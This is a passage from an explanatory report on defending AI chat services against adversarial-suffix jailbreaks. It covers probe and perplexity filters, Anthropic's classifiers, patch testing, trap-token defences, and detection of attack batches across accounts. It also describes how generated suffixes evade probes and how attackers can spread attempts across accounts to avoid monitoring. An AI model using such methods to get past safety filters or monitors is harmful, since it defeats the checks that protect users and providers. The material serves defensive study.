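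A probe produces a score for each token. As with perplexity, averaging these scores over a long prompt can hide a short harmful passage. Kramár and colleagues compared ways of combining the scores on Gemini 2.5 Flash. One probe averaged over the whole prompt, while another took weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and used the highest. The table also includes Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, prompted to act as a classifier.

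| | Whole-prompt average | Ten-token windows | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Legitimate security questions flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Ordinary very long prompts flagged | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Very long attacks missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |

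The averaging probe missed nearly every attack in very long prompts, while the windowed probe missed only 3%. But at a false positive rate of 0.7%, the windowed probe would raise seven million false alarms per billion ordinary requests. It would also flag people with legitimate security questions about ten times as often as other users. On these figures, a provider could use the windowed probe to choose which prompts to check more closely, but not to block prompts outright.

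In Google's cascade, the probe classifies the clear cases, both harmful and benign, and passes the uncertain ones to a language model. Sending 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower overall error than using either the probe or Flash alone, though the error bars are wide.

### Detection at a false positive rate of 1%

In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026), of the security company Zenity, tested probes on attacks from datasets left out of the probes' training. They used 13 datasets, nine of which contained attacks, and held each out in turn. They also tried following the user's message with an instruction asking the model to classify it as malicious or benign. The probe read the model's activations at the end of this instruction, and the system removed the instruction before the model answered.

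The table shows detection rates at a 1% false positive rate, averaged over the nine attack datasets.

| Model | Probe alone | Probe with instruction | Range with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.9% | 50.5% | 30.5% to 94.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 30.2% | 34.7% | 0.5% to 77.3% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 17.8% | 42.0% | 3.8% to 83.7% |

The best average detection rate is about 50%, even though the same probe had an AUROC of 0.94. AUROC covers every threshold, including many that would flag far too much harmless traffic. In the example with a billion requests, a filter with a detection rate of 50% and a false positive rate of 1% would catch 500 attacks and raise ten million false alarms.

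All three models did best on AdvBench's plainly worded requests. None of the nine datasets isolates adversarial suffixes, so the study doesn't show how well the probes detect them. The false positive rate may also be higher in live use, because the harmless prompts came partly from Dolly, and thresholds set on Dolly transferred badly to real users in the tests by Tehabsim and colleagues.

Tehabsim and colleagues tested suffixes using thresholds set on real users' prompts. One of their twelve attack families, SAA, combines a fixed template with an adversarial suffix. The table compares a linear probe with windowed perplexity at an intended false positive rate of 1%.

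| Model | Linear probe, all families | Windowed perplexity, all families | Linear probe, SAA | Windowed perplexity, SAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 36% | 17% | 0% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B | 42% | 16% | 0% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 29% | 12% | 0% | 100% |
| Vicuna-7B | 19% | 9% | 0% | 25% |

The probe caught more attacks overall than the perplexity filter, but none of the SAA prompts. The other three internal detectors did little better on SAA, detecting at most 9.8% of the prompts, on Vicuna. The perplexity filter caught every SAA prompt on three of the models, though it missed most other attacks. A provider that replaced its perplexity filter with a probe because of its higher average detection rate could therefore lose its protection against this suffix attack.

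The SAA prompts all contained the same harmful request, so Tehabsim and colleagues repeated the MTK test with 850 different requests at a false positive rate of 5%. On Llama-3-8B, MTK caught 0.7% of the prompts with the suffix and 96.9% without it. On Llama-2-7B, the rates were 11.2% and 93.5%. On Mistral, the suffix caused no such drop. The suffixes evidently changed the two Llama models' activations enough that MTK missed requests it would otherwise have flagged, although nobody had designed the suffixes to fool it.

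Suffixes from GCG were easier for MTK to detect. At the same 5% rate, it caught between 88% and 95% of them on three models and 43% on Llama-2-7B, which had only 42 test prompts. These are old models, and production probes may use more layers and better training data. The results still show that a probe's average over many attacks is a poor predictor of how well it detects suffixes.

### What Anthropic has published

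Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are language models trained to recognise requests and answers about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Other language models generate the training examples, following a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects. One classifier checks the prompt, and another checks the answer as the model writes it.

The best-known figures from the paper by Sharma and colleagues come from different versions of the filter. People spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype that refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. None of their reports contained a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly every question in a domain. No provider could offer a service that refuses so much, so this result is little evidence of how well a usable filter would resist attack.

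A later version covered only chemical weapons. It added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate, or 19 more refusals in the 5,000 conversations tested, and 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model. In automated tests, which replaced the human ones, it stopped 95% of jailbreaks, compared with 14% for the model alone. When Sharma and colleagues applied the same improvements to the prototype's wider list of weapons, the false positive rate was about 1.74%.

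Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*, a summary of both generations of the classifiers, mentions one universal jailbreak found in a bug bounty, a programme that pays people to find flaws. Sharma and colleagues report no universal jailbreaks in their bug bounty, so the summary may refer to the later public challenge.

The new generation of filters judges each answer together with its prompt, because testers had found answers that looked harmless on their own. Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs, including a rebuilt version of the older design. They counted a serious flaw when an attack got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the eight test questions.

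| Design | Computing cost | Serious flaws per million attempts | Refusals on live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two-classifier cascade | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The compute figures are relative to the older design. If that design still added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model, the last design would add less than 1%.

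Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025. Most of that drop can't come from the new design, since the rebuilt older design had a rate of only 0.073%. The final system also refused slightly more than the two-classifier cascade did. The 0.05% rate comes from a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. At that rate, a provider with a billion requests a day would refuse 500,000, though some could be real attacks.

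The evidence for greater security is also weaker than it looks in the table. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the last system and found one serious flaw in 198,000 attempts. At the older design's rate, they would have found between three and four on average, and one or none about 12% of the time by chance. They found no universal jailbreak, but expert testers outside the bounty programme found some in the two-classifier cascade, using automated tools and considerable effort.

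### Narrow filters, general filters and suffixes

Anthropic's figures describe filters for weapons content, and Google's describe a probe for cyberattacks. The paper by Kramár and colleagues informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini, but its error rates come from test sets and can't substitute for refusal rates on live traffic. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the first check in OpenAI's cascade screens for dangerous subjects, while the first check in Anthropic's screens for jailbreak attempts. A subject check could work better against adversarial suffixes because they leave the request readable.

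These figures don't measure how well a general filter works. A filter that also covers fraud, harassment and other common harms has to classify far more borderline requests. Even within weapons, moving from the chemical list to the wider one raised Anthropic's false positives from 0.38 percentage points to about 1.74%. A weapons classifier also isn't meant to stop a suffix attached to a request for help with fraud, however well it detects jailbreaks. The success rates for suffixes on AdvBench and similar sets therefore can't be compared directly with these providers' results.

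The providers' papers contain little about suffixes. Sharma and colleagues list GCG among the attacks that their output classifier reduces, but their main results combine all jailbreaks. The human testers of both generations of Anthropic's classifiers were free to choose their methods, so the hours they spent don't show how the classifiers would handle a large batch of generated suffixes. Kramár and colleagues' windowed probe missed 2.4% of a set of known jailbreaks that included GCG-style suffixes. This is the most relevant published figure, but it also covers other attacks, so the miss rate for suffixes alone could be much higher.

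## Checking whether a patch covers new variants

A provider that finds a working suffix in its logs can block that exact string within minutes, but a suffix generator can produce thousands of variants in the same time. The provider therefore also has to test how often new suffixes still work on the patched system. A filter retrained on examples can cover similar attacks, and changing the model itself may also stop suffixes that nobody has generated yet.

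### Blocking a string

Providers first faced this problem in July 2023, when the GCG suffixes became public. According to The New York Times' *Researchers Poke Holes in Safety Controls of ChatGPT and Other Chatbots* (2023), Zou and colleagues were surprised that methods they developed on open systems also worked on ChatGPT, Google Bard and Claude. On their project website, they contrasted their search with earlier jailbreaks, which took a lot of manual work to design and which providers could often patch easily.

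In *Researchers found a command that could ‘jailbreak’ chatbots like Bard and GPT*, Guinness reported that the published suffixes had apparently stopped working, but thought it highly unlikely that the companies had also patched the countless suffixes nobody had discovered yet.

An outside tester can't tell whether a string fails because the company blocked it or because the company retrained its model. Either way, the changes did not cover new suffixes on GPT-3.5. In 2024, suffixes generated by Kumar and colleagues still worked on nearly every request to GPT-3.5-Turbo within 200 attempts. The suffixes' low success rate on GPT-4 is harder to interpret, because they may have transferred badly to that model.

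A provider can't keep up with a suffix generator by blocklisting individual suffixes. Liao and Sun found an average of about 12,000 working suffixes for each request they could break, so a provider that blocked 11,000 of them would still leave 1,000. Blocking every suffix that a generator learned from would not be enough either, because SALSA's new suffixes worked on GPT-4o at least as often as its training suffixes did.

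Blocking known suffixes by exact match is still worthwhile. It causes almost no false alarms, because ordinary users almost never type a 20-token string of word fragments. It also stops people who copy a published suffix instead of generating their own. The benefit is largest for the few suffixes that work on many requests.

### Retraining a filter on a few examples

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested how much protection a provider can get from a handful of observed attacks. They used six kinds of jailbreak, including PAIR, requests in code and persuasion over several turns. For each kind, they gave the defence a few successful examples, and a language model then wrote up to 1,000 similar prompts aimed at other harmful requests, a step they call proliferation.

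The study compared five ways of using the enlarged set of examples. The first had a language model write text patterns that match the attacks. The second further trained the guard model, Llama Guard 2. The third trained a small classifier on numerical summaries of the prompts. The fourth showed the guard model the five attacks most similar to the prompt before each decision, and the fifth added protective text to the user's message.

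One set of test prompts used each attack in the same form as the examples, and the other used a changed form, such as a different code. All the test requests were new, so a filter could not succeed by memorizing requests from the examples. The protected models were GPT-4o, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B.

Retraining the guard model worked best. Retraining on one example of each attack cut the attacks' average success rate by 99.6% on the known forms and by 93.6% on the changed ones. The text patterns cut the success rate more than fifteenfold on the known forms, but lost much more of their effect on the changed ones than retraining did.

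Most of the protection depended on proliferation. When Peng and colleagues trained the guard model on only the one observed example, repeated many times, attacks succeeded 12% of the time across both test sets. With 1,000 generated prompts per attack, the rate was about 1.3%. If the two sets started from similar success rates, these figures imply that attacks succeeded against the unpatched systems about 38% of the time. Using a stronger language model to write the extra prompts also helped, but less consistently.

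Peng and colleagues set the retrained guard's threshold to keep the original refusal rate, so the improvement did not come from blocking more of everything. However, they used WildChat conversations both to train the guard and to measure refusals. They acknowledge that the guard may partly have adapted to WildChat, so its refusal rate on other traffic could be higher.

Although none of the six attacks was a suffix search, the figures can illustrate how a similar patch would affect a batch of suffixes. Suppose each suffix works 5% of the time before the patch, attempts are independent, and the attacker tries 100 suffixes per request.

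| Situation | Success per attempt | Attack success rate after 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 5% | 99% |
| Patch, known form (99.6% reduction) | 0.02% | 2% |
| Patch, changed form (93.6% reduction) | 0.32% | 27% |

After a fifteenfold reduction in the success rate of single attempts, a batch of 100 suffixes can still get through on more than a quarter of the requests, so a test with one attempt per request makes the patch look stronger than it is.

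Proliferation may also work less well on suffixes. A language model can summarise a role-play and write another in the same style, but its imitation of a random-looking suffix will probably have no effect on the target. A guard trained on such imitations might learn to flag any odd text, including harmless code and web addresses, as a perplexity filter does. A provider could instead run a suffix generator itself, which would produce as many working examples as it needed at almost no cost.

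Anthropic made a patch of this type in 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, Amazon researchers had found a prompting technique that got Claude Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, provide an exploit. Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the behaviour described in their report. It also said the technique had exposed no capability unique to its most advanced models, and that every other model it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration.

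The news aggregator ThreatCluster reported in *Anthropic Launches Cyber Jailbreak Severity Framework for Fable 5 Safeguards* (2026) that the new classifier blocks over 99% of attempts to exploit the vulnerability. That figure covers only the reported technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier handles techniques developed in response to it.

### Retraining the model

Adversarial training adds attack prompts, each paired with a refusal, to the model's training data. Peng and colleagues note that developers often do this before releasing a model, using attacks they found through their own automated testing. A generator is useful here because it can attach a different suffix to every training example.

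The model may learn to refuse text that looks like the generator's output instead of learning to refuse harmful requests. Adding harmless requests with suffixes, paired with normal answers, to the training data should make this less likely and would also help against over-refusal.

Protection against one kind of attack may not carry over to another. In Ehghaghi and colleagues' tests, extra safety training on natural-language attacks made Qwen3-4B more resistant to PAIR but less resistant to GCG. Tulu3-8B's broader safety training, however, multiplied the computation GCG needed for a 50% success rate by more than eight.

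Neither experiment trained a model on generated suffixes, so neither shows how much a provider would gain by doing so. The Qwen result is a reason to test a model trained this way on a different kind of suffix, such as readable ones if the training suffixes looked random. The provider would also have to recheck the retrained model's ordinary abilities and reset the thresholds of any probes that read its activations, so retraining is a slow response to a single batch.

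### Making the search itself harder

A defender can also try to make GCG and similar searches fail while they run. Du, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *TrapSuffix*, the first version of the *Snare* paper, add a small set of new weights to the model so that certain tokens act as traps. A search for a suffix lowers the loss *L*, which measures how improbable the compliant opening is. One part of the training makes a suffix with trap tokens look better to the search than an ordinary one:

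penalty = max(0, *L*(trap) − *L*(ordinary) + γ),

where γ is the required margin. If an ordinary suffix has a loss of 12 and γ is 1, the penalty disappears once the trap suffix has a loss of 11 or less. A loss of 11 still means that the compliant opening has a probability of only about 1 in 60,000. Another part of the training keeps the trap suffix's loss from falling much further. The search therefore tends to move towards the traps and get stuck there without finding a suffix that works.

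If a search succeeds, its suffix should contain trap tokens, which the provider can recognise. Du and colleagues report an average attack success rate below 0.01% and an average tracing rate of 87.9%. Because so few attacks succeeded, the tracing rate presumably includes suffixes that failed. The defence adds no computation when the model answers a request, and it uses about 16 megabytes of memory, compared with roughly 10,000 megabytes for a separate guard model. Du and colleagues also tested the defence against attackers who knew the trap tokens and say it remained effective.

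This protection is aimed at attackers who search on the defended model itself, which requires querying it repeatedly and getting back some score that shows whether a change brought them closer. Du and colleagues exclude attacks without such a search from their scope. A trained generator doesn't need one because its makers have already done the searching, often on other models, where the traps can't misdirect it.

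The new weights may still make old suffixes fail, since almost none transferred from a base model to its defended version in the *Snare* tests. But a generator trained on suffixes from several model families might produce suffixes that transfer more often, so a provider considering this defence would have to test it directly against generated suffixes.

### Noticing that a patch is needed

A provider can patch only the attacks it knows about. One way to notice a new attack is to watch for a change in the scores that a filter gives to incoming prompts. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested a monitor that compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with a stored sample of scores from harmless prompts. For each possible score *x*, it takes the share of prompts that score *x* or lower in both groups and finds the largest difference:

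*D* = max |share of recent scores ≤ *x* − share of stored scores ≤ *x*|.

If 95% of the stored scores are 0.5 or lower but only 60% of the recent ones are, *D* is at least 0.35. The monitor raises an alarm when *D* exceeds a threshold set using harmless traffic.

Leong tested the monitor with four safety classifiers and five kinds of change, one of which was the arrival of GCG suffixes. Repeating each combination 20 times at each of two window lengths gave 800 test cases. Each case had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 changed ones. The monitor passed a case if it raised an alarm after the change and raised none on a matching stream without the change. It passed 694 cases, or 86.8%. For GCG suffixes, the alarm came an average of 25 to 37 prompts after the change, depending on the classifier.

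All 106 failures were false alarms. The monitor went off before the change in 68 cases and on the matching harmless stream in 45, with seven cases in both groups. Failures were most common with suffixes, occurring in 13 of 40 cases on the DeBERTa classifier and 11 of 40 on Llama Guard 3. The suffixes can't have caused these alarms, because they had not yet arrived or were not in the stream. Leong does not identify why failures were more common in these cases.

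Detection is much easier in these tests than on live traffic, because the stream switches from no attacks to nothing but changed prompts. In a simulation with a constant share of attacks, that share had to be about 20% for the monitor to detect them 80% of the time. A running total like the one Alshaalan and Rodrigues use needed a share of only 4%, but took about 930 prompts to raise the alarm. In the earlier example with a billion requests a day, a batch of 100,000 makes up 0.01%, so a monitor on the provider's total traffic would have little chance of detecting it.

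Ordinary but varied traffic also triggers the monitor. When Leong mixed general questions, code, creative writing and longer conversations, the false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. The obvious remedy is to set the threshold using similarly mixed traffic.

Suffixes optimised to make a filter misclassify the prompt are even harder to detect this way. Leong collected 22 that had worked on DeBERTa and ran them through the monitor. It missed them in 38 of 40 runs, because DeBERTa gave most of them scores as low as those of harmless prompts. On Llama Guard 3, the same prompts raised the average score from 0.05 to 0.78, but the monitor still detected the change in only 14 of 40 runs because there were so few of them.

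Comparing two filters prompt by prompt worked better. DeBERTa wrongly scored 49 prompts with suffixes as safe. Of these, Llama Guard 3 flagged 37, GPT-4o-mini flagged 41, and another classifier, Text-Moderation, flagged 46. GPT-4o-mini also flagged 0.7% of 1,000 harmless prompts, a rate too high for blocking but low enough for selecting prompts for another automatic check. A second filter helps less if the attacker takes both into account. When Leong simulated this with two closely related classifiers, 11 of 20 prompts scored below the threshold on both.

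Peng and colleagues assume that warnings come instead from a slower review that finds harmful answers after the model has sent them. This seems more promising for suffixes because the review judges the answer rather than the prompt, so it won't miss an attack just because the suffix is new. However, at least one harmful answer will have reached the user before the review raises an alarm.

### A held-out generator test for patches

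To test whether a patch covers new variants, the provider first freezes the patch, including its threshold, and records the version. Testers then generate previously unused suffixes, attach them to harmful requests, and run the same requests through the old and patched systems. Some suffixes should come from the generator whose output prompted the patch, and some from generators whose output the provider did not use to build it.

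Suppose a provider retrains its filter on suffixes from generator A. Testers try 100 suffixes on each of 100 requests and get these hypothetical attack success rates.

| Suffixes | Before the patch | After the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Strings found in the logs | 45% | 0% |
| New suffixes from generator A | 45% | 4% |
| New suffixes from generator B | 40% | 33% |
| Readable suffixes from generator C | 20% | 19% |
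| No suffix, 100 tries | 2% | 2% |

If the provider tested only the strings in its logs, the patch would look perfect. The second row shows that the patch also works well on new strings from the same generator. But an attacker who switches to generator B still succeeds on a third of the requests, and with 100 requests, the drop from 40% to 33% could be chance. The provider therefore has little evidence that the patch protects against other generators.

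Testers have to compare the old and new filters at the same false positive rate. Otherwise, a provider can make almost any patch look effective by blocking more. Anthropic describes a "safety margin" around forbidden cybersecurity requests, within which it blocks many harmless ones out of caution, and says it made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Widening the margin is a legitimate response to a new attack, but it can stop more attacks even if the classifier is no better at recognising them. Testers can control for this by setting both filters to flag the same share of recent harmless traffic before comparing them.

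At the assumed price of a tenth of a cent per reply, each cell in the last four rows costs about $10, or $80 for all eight, which is cheap enough to repeat with every release. In Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt*, Nancy Wang, the chief technology officer of the password company 1Password, similarly recommends that every model update or prompt change automatically trigger a fixed set of attacks. A fixed set is useful for catching old weaknesses that return, but it gradually loses its value as a test of new variants because developers will use its failures to improve the next patch. Once they have trained on suffixes from generator B, they need another generator for the held-out part of the test.

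A held-out generator also doesn't adapt to the patch, whereas a real attacker can change methods after seeing which attempts fail. Adaptive attacks like this broke the 12 published defences mentioned earlier. The provider should therefore also give the patched system to testers who know how it works, and treat the held-out generator's success rate as a minimum for what a real attacker could achieve.

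### How long a patch takes

The test should also record the time between the first successful attack and the moment the patch protects all users. Noting when the provider noticed the attack and when the patch was ready helps show whether the provider needs better monitoring or a faster way to retrain and check its filter.

Blocking a string may take minutes, but retraining a classifier can take weeks. ThreatCluster reports that Fable 5 returned on 1 July 2026 after a 19-day suspension, during which nobody could use the jailbreak. Anthropic later took several weeks to retrain Fable 5's biology classifier to allow more harmless questions. Its staff rewrote the rules on permitted and forbidden content, asked experts for comments, produced new training data and checked that the classifier still caught harmful requests. A provider that skips these checks can respond faster but may block legitimate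 users.

In the earlier cost example, an attacker sending 100,000 queries one after another needed 139 hours, or just under six days. If the provider kept the model online and took 19 days to patch it, the attacker would have all the answers long before the patch was ready. Peng and colleagues therefore argue that rapid response is best suited to harms that build up over many exchanges. When a single answer can cause serious damage, a patch that arrives even an hour later is too late to prevent it.

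People outside the company often can't find out how long a patch will take. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Gleave describes developers who listen to reports but dispute their severity, set their own timetables for updates and don't guarantee they will act. Gleave leads FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for several developers before release, so even someone with unusually good contacts has this experience.

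### Whether attacks can become unaffordable

Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, has published a proof that no series of patches can end this process. Help Net Security summarises the result as saying that for any finite set of guardrails, some prompt makes the AI system disregard them. The proof builds on Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems of 1931, which show that a consistent system with a finite set of rules has limits on what it can prove. Adding a guardrail produces another finite set, so the proof still applies. A system that refused every request would be an exception, so the result presumably concerns systems that remain useful.

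The proof establishes that such a prompt exists, but gives no method for finding it and no estimate of the effort required. It holds whether finding the prompt would take a minute or a century. Vassilev's recommendation depends on this difference. He wants providers to search constantly for new attacks, update their guardrails after each discovery and limit the damage when an attack succeeds, until finding another one costs more than attackers can afford.

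*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes how FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions to estimate what an attacker would have to spend. The testers combined more than 60 published jailbreak techniques into 1,500 attacks per model, 1,000 at random and 500 with expert guidance. They counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. The results are in the press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026).

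| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | Above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | Above $14,200 |

The gap shows that Vassilev's aim is at least partly achievable. All four models have finite guardrails, so the proof applies to each, but the same search was more than a hundred times cheaper on Grok 4.5 than on the two strongest models. FAR.AI adds that when one model refuses a request, attackers can take it to another. The cost for someone who only wants an answer therefore depends on the weakest model capable of giving it.

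If $14,200 is what the unsuccessful search cost, the true average cost of finding a jailbreak could be lower. If the average were $4,700, a $14,200 search would find nothing about 5% of the time. The attacks also came from published techniques, and someone who develops a new one may have very different costs. The release gives no separate result for suffixes.

Patches alone are unlikely to make answers obtained with generated suffixes unaffordable. At a tenth of a cent per query and a 5% chance of success per attempt, a successful request costs two cents on average. A patch that stops 93.6% of the attempts that would have succeeded raises this to about 31 cents, and one that stops 99.6% raises it to $5. Even $5 would be a small obstacle to someone who badly wants one particular answer, but 1,000 answers would cost $5,000. Closing the attacker's accounts after repeated attempts could cost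 them far more than the queries do.

### Deciding what to patch first

A provider with several known jailbreaks also has to decide which one to fix first. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, has published a framework for rating jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the framework gives each jailbreak four scores from 0 to 3. Kumari writes in *Explained* that organisations can use the ratings to identify the most serious weaknesses and prioritise fixes.

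| Score | Meaning of 0 | Meaning of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing models or tools | Similar to a model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one specific action or target | Works across unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
| Ease of deployment | Needs an expert to guide it | A novice can run it automatically |
| Ease of discovery | Needs great expense or special access | Anyone can look it up |

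The scores combine into a rating from low to critical. Capability gain matters most and limits how far the other scores can move the result. It is measured against the tools available at the time, so the same jailbreak can receive a lower rating later. Version 1.0 is open for comments until 21 December 2026, and the Forum advises against relying on it before then.

A public suffix generator would probably score high on ease of deployment and discovery, because it automates most of the attack and anyone can obtain it. Its scope depends on how many kinds of request the suffixes work on. But its capability gain is zero if attackers could get everything in the target's answers from existing tools. A batch of suffixes that succeeds on 90% of easy requests could then rank below a hand-written prompt that works only occasionally but helps an expert attack a power grid. The attack success rate alone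 is therefore a poor guide to what a provider should patch first.

Anthropic published a similar draft in July 2026, with five levels from CJS-0 to CJS-4. A jailbreak with no capability gain gets the lowest initial level, whatever its other scores. Reviewers can raise the final level but not lower it, and one permitted reason is that no fix is likely soon. New suffixes that keep getting past each retrained filter could meet that condition, even if the provider has already blocklisted every string it has seen.

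## Detecting a batch across requests and accounts

Someone who tries suffixes in bulk fails most of the time, and on a closed model every failure goes through the provider's servers. If a success takes 20 attempts on average, it leaves about 19 failures in the provider's logs. Batch-level monitoring uses these records to find patterns across many requests or accounts, which a filter that checks one prompt at a time doesn't do.

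### Counting flags by account

Suppose a weak filter flags only 30% of prompts with suffixes and 0.1% of legitimate prompts. A single flag has no consequences, but the provider reviews any account that collects three in a month. If a user sends *n* prompts and the filter flags each with probability *r*, independently of the others, the chance of at least three flags is

1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ − *nr*(1 − *r*)ⁿ⁻¹ − ½*n*(*n* − 1)*r*²(1 − *r*)ⁿ⁻².

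An attacker who makes 20 attempts has a 96.5% chance of reaching three flags, compared with 0.015% for a legitimate user who sends 100 requests. In a service with 100 million such legitimate users, about 15,000 would reach three flags every month. Reviewing their accounts at ten minutes each would take 2,500 hours, or about 16 people working full-time.

The provider can trade missed attackers against review work by changing the number of flags it requires.

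| Flags required | Attackers caught | Legitimate users to review, out of 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 9.5 million |
| 2 | 99.2% | 464,000 |
| 3 | 96.5% | 15,000 |
| 4 | 89.3% | 360 |
| 5 | 76.2% | 7 |

Counting flags by account also makes each alarm much more likely to indicate a real attacker. If the service has 1,000 attackers, their 20,000 attempts produce 6,000 flags, while legitimate users' ten billion requests produce ten million. Only 0.06% of flags then come from real attacks. If reviewers see only accounts with at least three flags, they get 965 attackers and 15,000 other people, so 6% of the accounts belong to attackers, a hundred times the share among single flags.

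Reviewers may still be too slow to prevent the first harmful answer, because a program can make 20 attempts in a minute or two. The third flag arrives after ten attempts on average. If the provider automatically suspended accounts at the third flag, about 62% of attackers would lose access before any attempt succeeded (assuming each attempt has a 5% chance of success, whether or not the filter flags it). The same rule would also suspend 15,000 legitimate users a month. Having a person review each account before suspending it avoids most of those mistakes, but the main benefit is then to stop attackers from getting more harmful answers after the first.

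### Where the calculation breaks down

Flags are not independent, because some users do legitimate work that resembles an attack, such as security research. Suppose one user in 1,000 does such work and the filter flags 2% of that person's prompts. The overall false positive rate rises only from 0.1% to 0.102%, but each of these users has a 32% chance of collecting at least three flags in 100 requests. The group therefore adds about 32,000 people to the review queue, twice as many as everyone else combined. Some of them would return every month unless the reviewers recorded their earlier decisions.

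The 96.5% figure is also optimistic, because a filter's misses tend to be concentrated in certain generators. In an extreme case, a filter might flag every suffix from three of ten generators and none from the other seven. If each attacker used only one generator, and attackers were spread evenly across the ten, the filter would still detect 30% of suffixes, but only 30% of attackers would reach three flags.

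A fixed threshold for flags doesn't work for large business accounts either. An app that sends 100,000 legitimate requests a month would collect about 100 false flags, give or take ten. One attacker among its users would add about six, which is within the normal variation. The provider has to compare the number of flags with the number expected for that volume of traffic, or count flags per user if the app passes on its user IDs.

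Attackers can spread their attempts over time or over several accounts, so that no single account looks unusual. They can also test suffixes on open models, where the provider doesn't see their failures. But this testing is of limited help, because suffixes transfer unreliably and many still fail on the provider's model. At a detection rate of 30%, the 123 or more attempts that Rajput and Subramanyam needed for each success on GPT-4o would produce about 37 or more flags.

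### Finding similar requests

Providers can group requests by similarity as well as by account. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends looking for near-duplicates of prompts that the system has already refused, and calls high similarity among them a strong sign of repeated jailbreak attempts. A suffix attack fits this description well because the attacker keeps the request and changes only the ending. The restriction to refused prompts is important because apps send the same legitimate template thousands of times, and ordinary users often repeat a question when they don't like the answer.

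Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a system that makes such comparisons across accounts while users wait for their answers. They had a different threat in mind, cyberattacks that someone splits into harmless-looking tasks for many AI agents. For each new request, their monitor

- gives the conversation a suspicion score, as an ordinary monitor would;
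- converts the conversation into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings;
- adds it to the group of earlier conversations with the closest average embedding, or starts a new group if none is close enough;
- asks a language model to judge the request together with the most suspicious earlier ones in its group, if the new score is high or the group has accumulated enough suspicious material.

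Comparing each request with group averages reduces computation. If ten million conversations form 10,000 groups, the monitor makes 10,000 comparisons per request instead of ten million. The language model is the slow part, but it reviews only a few requests, so about 99% of traffic has almost no extra delay.

Brown and colleagues hid attack conversations among 10 or 100 times as many harmless ones. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any harmful request in it.

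| Harmless conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Single conversations | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | Single conversations | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Single conversations | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 85.0% | 4.30% |

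Monitoring across accounts helps in every comparison, but it still refuses far too many harmless conversations for a general service. Real attacks are also much rarer than one conversation in 100. Brown and colleagues say the advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows, although these figures don't clearly show this.

Six testers attacked the monitor for two months using 1,159 user IDs, and it also caught ordinary jailbreaks. This accidental result is the most relevant to suffixes. The testers had reused variants of the same attack under different IDs, so the monitor could evaluate several variants together. It flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up across sessions, whereas a longer history within one conversation stopped helping after the first few thousand tokens.

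Those jailbreaks disguised the request as ordinary programming work, and none of the testers' four kinds of attack was a suffix search. A hundred suffixes on one request would probably end up in the same group because they share that request. If the batch covers 1,000 different requests, grouping by meaning could split it across many groups, and the provider would then have to group prompts by their endings. Alshaalan and Rodrigues' change-point detector estimates where a suffix begins, so it could help separate the suffix from the request, but nobody seems to have tested it together with this kind of grouping.

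### What providers report doing

The clearest public example of detecting a batch concerns distillation, or training one model on another's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A typical prompt, harmless on its own, asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst. The pattern became clear when variations of such a prompt arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts.

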